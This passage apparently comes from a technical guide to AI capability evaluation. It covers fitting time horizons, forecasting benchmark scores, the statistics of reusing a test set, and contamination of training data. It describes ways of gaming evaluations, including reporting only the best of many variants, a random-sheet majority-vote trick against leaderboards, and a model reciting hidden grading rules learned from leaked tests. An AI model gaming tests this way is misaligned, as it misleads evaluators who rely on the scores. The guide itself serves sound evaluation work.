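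*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

- *p* is the probability of success on one attempt.
- *t* is the task's length in human time.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.832, and σ(0.832) is about 70%.

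METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make that model's observed successes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four tasks counts as two.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security company Irregular, fixes a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate. For the imaginary model above, the horizon is 12 minutes at 80% success, 2 hours at 50% and 78 hours at 10%. The 10% horizon depends heavily on the slope, β, and would fall to 31 hours if β were 0.8. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its data couldn't show which figure was right.

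### Why one shared slope predicted best

In March 2026 METR compared more than ten ways of drawing the curve by leaving out one family at a time:

1. Take one model and one task family, and remove that model's attempts at the family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining data.
3. Use the curve to predict the model's success on the removed tasks from their lengths.
4. Score the predictions by squared error, and by a second measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.
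5. Repeat for every family and model.

The version that did best on both measures used the formula above but gave all models the same slope. For 20 models, that means fitting 21 numbers instead of 40.

Separate slopes always fit the original data at least as well as a shared slope, because the fitting program could make them all equal if that fit best. But each separate slope is estimated from one model's results, so it also fits their noise. Suppose the models' true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. Using a model's own estimate gives an expected squared error of 0.0225. Using the average of 20 independent estimates gives 0.0035, less than a sixth as much, even though it ignores real differences between models.

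Some of the noise comes from models occasionally failing very easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on these tasks but the model succeeds on only 90%, the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the failures. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A slope shared across models is steadier because one model's failures can't move it far.

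METR's test holds out task families but not models or dates, so it can't show that future models will have the same slope. The fit also included other models' attempts at the omitted family, though one family in 80 should barely affect a shared slope. Testing on entirely new tasks would be stricter. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, and the new horizons generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised, so much of that agreement was to be expected.

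Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison on 26 models with their own cross-validation. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. A flexible curve shared by all the models predicted held-out results even better, whereas METR had found no improvement from fitting a separate flexible curve to each model. The added flexibility seems to help here when the curve is estimated from every model's data.

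The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Item response theory, which exam designers have long used, estimates difficulty from the pattern of successes instead. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies a common version to language models:

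*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If *a* is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

The fit estimates all three quantities together from a table of which models solved which tasks. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives the scale meaning by tying difficulty to human completion time. Researchers can then use models' results on a task to estimate how long it would take a person.

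The method is flexible, but with 228 tasks and 26 models it has 482 fitted parameters, compared with 27 for time horizons with a shared slope. It also can't predict results on a task that no model has attempted, because nobody has estimated the task's difficulty. The time-horizon formula can predict them if somebody has timed a person doing the task.

To test the fit on a new model, evaluators should keep *a* and *b* fixed, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does. They should then estimate the model's ability from some task families and predict its results on the others.

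### Capability indices

A capability index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The method fits an ability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. It estimates these 255 parameters from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

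On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for 81% of the variation in scores on average, but this isn't a test because the same scores went into the fit. The paper's comparison with METR's time horizons is better evidence because the time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a line based on one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. A line based on FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but there were only about ten models to compare.

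A test on a random split is still fairly easy to pass. Most of the held-out models were released around the same time as some of the fitted models, and both scales rise over time, so even a mediocre index would show some agreement. A harder test would be to fit the line to models released before a certain date and predict the later ones.

The index also reduces each model's abilities to a single score. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer that used a general index to rule out a specialised skill could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at it.

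| Method | What evaluators fit | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A horizon for each model, with separate or shared slopes | Predict results on new task families from human times |
| Item response theory | An ability for each model; a difficulty and discrimination for each task | Fix the task values, then predict part of a new model's results from the rest |
| Capability index | An ability for each model; a difficulty and slope for each benchmark | Predict a new model's scores on benchmarks left out when estimating its ability |
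| Trend forecast | A curve through past results | Predict models released after the forecasters fixed the curve |

### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

The oldest capability forecasts use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss (its average prediction error) from its size and the data or computing power used in training. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small particle-physics models, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the computing power used for the largest model in the fit. The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66%.

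Adding parameters to a scaling law can make its predictions on new data worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas with two, three and five parameters to small training runs, and the error on those runs fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%. On held-out runs, the error fell and then rose.

Predicting loss is also easier than predicting what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to predict capabilities. Before training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's success on groups of coding problems, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

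Outsiders rarely have a series of small models trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues (2024) worked around this with observational scaling laws, which use public models from many developers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ruan and colleagues summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks as a few underlying abilities, then used those abilities to predict scores on other, more complex tasks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size.

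*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) considers a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 76.7% of the scores are missing. A separate prediction formula for each benchmark often has more free parameters than there are models to fit it to, so it could match those models' scores perfectly without being able to predict the scores of other models.

Training on test tasks can make scores look more predictable, according to earlier work discussed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). A forecast can therefore do well when tested because developers trained their models for the benchmark.

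### Running a backtest

A backtest asks how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. Suppose the team with 240 tasks also has older models' scores on tasks of this kind, and wants to forecast the next model's success rate six months ahead. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the quantity, how far ahead the forecast looks, and the error threshold. Here, the forecast may be more than five points too low at most 10% of the time.
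2. Choose a past date and hide everything published after it. This includes later models' scores and any task difficulties estimated with their help.
3. Fit the method to what remains and forecast the score six months later.
4. Record the size and direction of the error.
5. Move the date forward and repeat, now including the data from the period just tested.
6. Compare the errors with the threshold, and with a simple rule such as "scores will rise as much as in the last six months".
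7. Fix the method and publish a forecast for a date still to come.

If the team changes the method after the sixth step, the past results become development data, and only the published forecast is still a test.

The threshold in this example would be very hard to meet. If the team made eight forecasts and none was more than five points too low, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be about 31%, even if the forecasts were independent. Getting the bound below 10% would take 29 forecasts without a miss. A backtest over a few years can expose a bad method, but it will rarely include enough forecasts to show that a method is good.

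Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 models. They divided the models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and tested it on that group. Some methods predicted scores directly from computing power or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either the model's Elo rating, based on people's votes on Chatbot Arena, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The researchers calculated PC-1 without later data or the benchmark they were predicting.

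The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

| Forecast from | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts used release date and Elo, the second-best method, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading public models. These forecasts extended about a year ahead, but some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest gave little evidence about errors in year-ahead forecasts.

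### How the forecasts for 2025 scored

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts for January 2026. Around the same time, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported the predictions that May, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared them with the outcomes.

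| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and Pimpale and colleagues' forecast assumed little elicitation. Their SWE-bench and Cybench forecasts assumed the best public scaffolds.

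Epoch AI concludes that the survey's benchmark forecasts were mostly right. Whether that is fair depends on how large an error is allowed. With a threshold of 10 points, the forecasts pass on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath but fail on Cybench and OSWorld. With a threshold of 15 points, they fail only on Cybench. Anyone choosing between these thresholds now would already know which one makes the forecasts look better.

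The direction of the errors matters too. Both sets of forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too high, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. But both sets of forecasts were too low, by 16 and 20 points, for Cybench, the benchmark in the table most directly related to a dangerous capability. With an error that large, the team in the running example would forecast 10% for a model that then scored 26% or more. The team can use a forecast like this to help decide when to test again, but not as a substitute for the test.

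The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. By mean squared error, these forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time (0.26 against 0.25), although three events are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

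### Past models are few and related

METR's January 2026 update includes only 11 models that were the best available when they came out. These models resemble one another because developers copy successful methods, train on similar data and often build a new model from an old one. If the models' distances from a trend line had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 11 models would provide about as much information about the average distance from the line as three independent ones.

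A single change in how models are built can also affect every later model. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to their index in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the forecast's errors on these models probably share one cause.

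Evaluators can watch for changes in the rate of progress, but they will often get false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate within two to three months. When the rate hadn't changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Trends that agree now and diverge later

Even plentiful data may not distinguish two trends before they diverge. Suppose the best time horizon today is one hour. It could double every four months indefinitely, or it could start growing at almost the same rate but level off at 100 hours.

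| Time from now | Continued doubling | Levelling off at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 0.125 hours | 0.126 hours |
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In one year | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| In two years | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| In three years | 512 hours | 84 hours |

The two curves' past values differ by less than 1%, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The data collected so far are therefore too imprecise for any measure of fit to distinguish the curves.

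*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted a curve that levels off to METR's time horizons and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025. This type of curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth, so the fit allowed at most one more doubling from the June 2025 level. METR's estimates rose about sixfold, from 2 hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This counts against that particular curve, but the later estimate is very uncertain, and a curve with a higher ceiling would still fit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such fits are unstable because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the early, rising part of the curve.

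Forecasters can publish both curves in advance, together with a date by which they should differ by more than the measurement error. Two years may be too soon, since the table's forecasts for that point, 39 and 64 hours, are less than a factor of two apart. Waiting longer would mean measuring even longer horizons, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. When the first curve reaches 16 hours, the second is at 14, an even smaller gap. Testing which forecast is right would therefore require many more long tasks, and METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

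## Limiting the error from repeated use of a test set

Test tasks are expensive to write, especially long ones, so evaluators have good reason to reuse them. Suppose the custodian runs the team's set-up on the 160 sealed tasks and reports a score of 11%. An engineer adds a planning tool, asks for another run and gets 14%, so she keeps the tool. Her next change lowers the score to 12%, so she undoes it. Nobody on the team has read a test question, but the engineer has used test scores to choose what goes into the set-up, so the test set has become calibration data.

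Adaptive reuse means using results from a test set to choose what to try on it next. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a held-out score is accurate only if the model is independent of the held-out data. Once a team makes changes based on that score, the score can keep rising while true performance stays the same.

### Picking the best of ten

Choosing the variant with the highest test score tends to overstate its success rate, even if the team never revises its set-up in response to earlier scores. Suppose the team tries ten variants on the test tasks, and each has a true success rate of 10%. The 160 tasks give about as much information as 84 independent ones, so each score has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 15%, although the variant that earned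 it is no better than the other nine.

The errors won't be independent, because all ten variants attempt the same tasks. If the test set contains many easy tasks, all the scores rise together, which doesn't make one variant look better than another. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 the best variant would score about 13.6%, and with 0.8 about 12.3%. The errors of ten rewordings of one prompt are probably highly correlated, and those of ten different scaffolds less so.

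Repeated use of a test set causes false alarms, as other overfitting does. If errors are independent, ten variants would all stay below the pass line only about 11% of the time, compared with 80% for a single variant.

Picking the lowest of several scores is the dangerous mistake. Suppose a developer whose model fails the test filters the training data, retrains the model and submits it again, testing up to ten versions in all. If every version has a true success rate of 20%, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent, and about 25% if they have a correlation of 0.5. A developer who tests ten versions at once and publishes only the lowest score gets the same advantage.

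### How the error grows with the number of runs

If the team fixes *k* variants before seeing any test result, the possible error grows slowly. With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores on *n* independent tasks lie within

√(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

of their true rates. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that one score misses its true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). The chance that any of the *k* scores misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With *n* = 84 and δ = 5%, it is 14.8 points for one variant, 18.9 for ten and 25.1 for a thousand. These figures are wide because the inequality has to hold for any success rate, including 50%, where scores vary most.

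The formula no longer applies once earlier scores guide later choices. In the worst case, the error then grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt (2015) observe in *The Ladder* that ordinary competition leaderboards are vulnerable to this faster growth.

A test of 160 yes-or-no questions shows how someone could exploit it without seeing any of them:

1. Submit *k* sheets of random answers and note their scores.
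2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%, and reverse every answer on the others.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the resulting sheets.

Each sheet is now right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. Ten sheets give an expected score of about 58%, 40 give about 66% and 160 give about 79%. On new questions the method would still score 50%.

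Nobody could do this with tasks that require breaking into a computer, because random attempts would almost all fail. The worst case therefore sets an upper limit on the problem but doesn't predict what an honest team will experience. However, a program that rewrites prompts after every test score searches for the same kind of accidental advantage, and it can make hundreds of attempts in a night.

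### Protecting a test set by revealing less

Researchers have designed ways to reuse a test set safely by controlling what people learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a "reusable holdout". In the terms of the running example, it works like this:

1. The team tunes a variant on the development set and submits it.
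2. The custodian's program scores it on both sets and compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, such as four points, plus a small random number.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development score, so the team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

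The noise keeps any single test task from having much influence on an answer, so the team can't tune its set-up to the quirks of particular tasks. Dwork and colleagues tried the method on data with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. Each set had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 variables to choose from. An analyst who used the ordinary test set both to select 500 variables and to check the result measured an accuracy of over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this error, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find useful variables.

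The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, is simpler:

1. Score each new submission on the test set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Competitors never see small changes in the score, so they can't learn from them. The published score can also rise only a limited number of times, at most about twenty with a step of five points, however many submissions people make.

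Both methods work better with thousands of test items than with 160. Hardt says the number of safe uses of a reusable holdout grows roughly as the square of its size, but the actual number also depends on constants. By the theorem in Dwork and colleagues' paper, guaranteeing that ten answers are accurate to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes about a million tasks, even with a budget of one. They say the settings required by the proof are not intended for direct use, and much looser ones worked in their experiment.

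Looser settings wouldn't solve the team's problem, though. The 80 development tasks and 160 test tasks are both small samples, and for a model with a true rate of 10%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Even without overfitting, the gap would exceed a four-point threshold nearly half the time, and the team would soon use up its budget. Raising the threshold to 11 points would prevent most of these false alarms, but the program could then report 10% for a model that scored 20% on the test set.

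The Ladder's guarantee is no more useful here. For ten submissions and 160 independent tasks, it limits the error to about 55 points, and limiting it to ten points would take around 26,000 tasks. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate at which the error shrinks with the number of tasks *n* from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4), but for 160 tasks this reduces the error by a factor of only about 1.4, ignoring constants. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. The Ladder is also unsuited to a rule-out claim, because it reports the best score so far. If one version of a model scored 16% and a later one scored 9%, it would still report 16%.

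### What happened to real test sets

The theory led many researchers to expect severe overfitting on popular benchmarks. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, improvements on the old test sets corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If reuse had caused the fall in accuracy, those improvements should have largely disappeared. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

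Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one test set throughout a competition but uses a separate set, only once, to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a second study from that year, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the rankings on the two sets in over a hundred competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already seen little overfitting in the one Kaggle competition they examined.

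More recent evidence about language models is less comforting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes, let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% chance of winning each vote. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that even a few could bring large gains.

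LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper, saying that other developers were also welcome to submit more models and that one developer testing more often than another does not make the system unfair to the other. It also said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in 2024. This reply answers the complaint about favouritism better than the complaint about selection. If every developer tested ten variants and published one score, they would all have the same advantage, but the public still couldn't tell how much of a score came from luck. Part of the gain from choosing the top-scoring variant may be real, since some variants are better than others. Scoring the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice would remove the part due to luck.

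DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote from scratch to limit the chance that answers were already in training data. For MaxxBench, published in October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, sometimes only slightly, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents' scores fell sharply on the changed tasks.

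*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which is mainly about test examples found in training data, includes a replication with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on both sets, but its success rate fell slightly more, by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The models attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice. Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Even with only one attempt per task, the standard errors would be about seven and six points, and repeated attempts at matched tasks should make them smaller. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark, but the modified tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images seem to have been. Testing models that predate DeepSWE would help distinguish these explanations,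 because their developers couldn't have tuned them to it. If those models lost just as much, the changes to the tasks would be the more likely cause.

### Why these findings may disagree

The size of the test sets is part of the answer. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 0.3 points. Picking the best of ten equally good classifiers would inflate the score by less than half a point, compared with five points in the running example. The evidence from large image benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a team can safely reuse 160 tasks.

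The studies also measured different things. *train test split* (2025), a blog post that simulates test-set reuse, describes Recht's distinction between two kinds of overfitting. *Adaptive* overfitting happens when people have looked at a test set so often that their model does worse on a new random sample of the same kind. *Contextual* overfitting happens when the model does worse because the new data differ. Kaggle's two test sets usually come from the same pool, so comparing them is a good test for adaptive overfitting but gives little evidence of contextual overfitting. MaxxBench changes the tasks on purpose, so it can reveal contextual overfitting but can't show how much damage repeated scoring did.

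Developers also have many more ways to respond to a benchmark than they did in 2019. ImageNet researchers mostly competed on a fixed training set, but a developer of language models can create thousands of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, or train the model on whatever the benchmark's grader seems to reward. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" when the test examples stay out of the training data. The resulting skill may be real but narrow. Shibaev and colleagues, cited in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), found that improvements from optimising for one coding benchmark carried over only partly to other evaluations.

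Finally, a Kaggle competitor can't choose which result counts, because the final test set determines the ranking. Private testing on Chatbot Arena gave developers that choice. The danger of reusing a test set in a capability evaluation depends heavily on which case the evaluation resembles. A team that looks at its test score twice and reports both results probably does little harm, but a developer who is under pressure to release a model, has a small test set and can choose which runs to report could do a lot of harm.

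### A budget for test runs

Using the test set only once is safest, but a developer may reasonably want a second run after fixing a model that failed. The team can allow for this in advance by dividing its 5% chance of false reassurance among the planned runs. The table uses the same normal approximation as the original pass line.

| Runs allowed | False reassurance allowed per run | Most successes that pass, out of 160 | Approximate chance that a 10% model passes a given run |
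|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 18 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 17 | 59% |
| 5 | 1% | 15 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 14 | 35% |

This division is valid even if the developer changes the model after each failure, as long as the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail" and testing stops at the first pass. Before the third run, the only results the developer can have received are two failures. After two failures, the developer would have submitted the same third version whichever tasks were in the test set, so that version counts as fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues use a more general form of this argument in a second method, SparseValidate, which limits how often a test can give the rarer of two answers.

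The argument would fail if the custodian returned exact scores, because each run on 160 tasks has 161 possible scores. There would be 25,921 possible pairs of results before the third run, and the developer could respond differently to each. The custodian should also withhold transcripts until testing ends, since one transcript can reveal much more than a score. Withholding them makes it harder to repair a model that fails, but the developer can still use the 80 development tasks to find out what went wrong.

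Hardt argues that asking analysts to fix everything in advance is generally too restrictive, because modern data analysis is adaptive by nature. This is a fair objection to applying such rules to all research, but it is weaker for a release decision, where the team can explore freely on the development tasks and only has to limit its use of the sealed ones.

A run that crashes because of a broken tool needn't count against the budget if the frozen rules already cover such crashes. A run that someone stops after seeing disappointing results should count, and so should runs on earlier models if their results influenced the current set-up.

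### Disclosing every run

A budget helps outsiders only if they can check that the team kept to it. The evaluation report should therefore list every run on the test set, including abandoned ones, with the version tested, the result, and who learned what. The custodian's access log already contains most of this. If a developer tested ten versions and published one, readers could see from the list that the real chance of false reassurance was closer to 40% than 5%.

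Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a similar norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The number of test runs should be added, because even a score on clean tasks can be misleading if the developer chose the best of many attempts.

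### Rotating and retiring tasks

When the budget is used up, the team can move the 160 tasks into its development set and write new ones for the next test. Because that is expensive, it might replace only ten of the forty families at a time. Comparing the scores on old and new families then gives a very rough check for overfitting. With 40 new tasks and 120 old ones, the difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points for a model scoring 10%, so only a gap of around 15 points or more would stand out clearly. Partial replacement also doesn't restore the whole budget, because the team keeps whatever it learned about the old families from earlier results.

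The team should write the new families to the same brief as the old ones and choose among them at random. It should not keep only the tasks that the current model fails, because a model that succeeds on 20% of all new tasks would score much lower on a set chosen from its own failures, and the team could then wrongly clear it. Choosing tasks this way can also cause problems for research benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers alternate between training models and collecting examples designed to defeat them.

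Eventually, replacing individual tasks is no longer enough. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark it had released 18 months earlier because of flawed tests and leaked content, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. By October 2026, SWE-bench Pro had a revised version too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites an argument by Nadgir and colleagues that some flaws surface only when agents become strong enough to reach them, so a benchmark needs maintenance even after models approach its maximum score. A team that expects to test several generations of models should therefore budget for new tasks and decide what will make it retire the old ones before testing begins.

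## Finding and correcting for test content in training data

Retiring old tasks limits what people can learn from test scores, but a model can also learn from the tasks themselves if questions, answers or hidden grading rules get into its training data. This is called contamination, and it can spoil a test set even on its first use.

### How test content gets into training data

The most familiar way for test content to enter training data is through text on the web. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original may still collect a copy. Developers can also introduce test content by using synthetic training data generated by a model trained on the test.

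Training data can contain "semantic duplicates" of a test task, which are examples that are worded differently but teach its solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, covering all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces.

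Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, can also introduce test content. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

Even hidden grading rules can leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks an agent for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks from the same benchmark, the model stated apparent hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, according to an automated judge.

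### What a leak does to the score

If a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, and the model succeeds on a share *r* of those and *p* of the rest, then

observed rate = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cr*.

Suppose the team's model has a true success rate of 10%, but 10% of the test tasks have leaked and the model passes 90% of those. The observed rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. Much smaller leaks also inflate the rate enough to matter.

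| Leaked families, out of 40 | Expected score of a 10% model | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 12% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 36% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *cr*) / (1 − *c*).

This correction is hard to use because evaluators rarely know *c* or *r*. With an observed rate of 18% and a 10% leak, the true rate is 10% if the model passes 90% of the leaked tasks, but 14.4% if it passes only half. If the team wrongly assumes a 15% leak and a 90% pass rate, it will estimate the true rate at 5.3%. Overestimating the leak is the dangerous mistake when the team wants to rule out a capability, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

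Contamination mostly causes false alarms. A model that stays below the capability threshold despite a leak would probably have stayed below it without one. But a leak can also cause false reassurance. If the development tasks have leaked, the model may solve them from memory regardless of its tools. The team then sees little benefit from a better scaffold and stops tuning too early. A model may also follow a remembered rule that no longer applies, as Kimi K3.1 did when researchers edited a task to contradict the old rule, and so may fail a task it might otherwise have solved.

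### What each detection method can show

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap: search the training data for strings of words from the test | The text was in the training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Canary string: put a unique code in the benchmark's files, then look for it in the training data or the model's output | The model's training data included the code, probably with the test | Copies that omit the code |
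| Unusually low loss: check whether the model finds the test text more predictable than similar text | Possible exposure | Exposure too weak to stand out |
| Completion test: give the model part of the test and see whether it writes more of it | Memorised text, if the match is long and specific | Content the model learned but can't recite |
| Freshly written equivalents: compare scores on old and new tasks | The score depends on the old set, unless the new tasks are harder | Practice that helps equally on both sets |
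| Altered tasks: change the wording or requirements | The score depends on what changed | Learning that survives the change |
| Comparison by date: compare tasks published before and after the model's training data ends | A pattern that a leak would explain | Later leaks, or changes in difficulty that hide the pattern |

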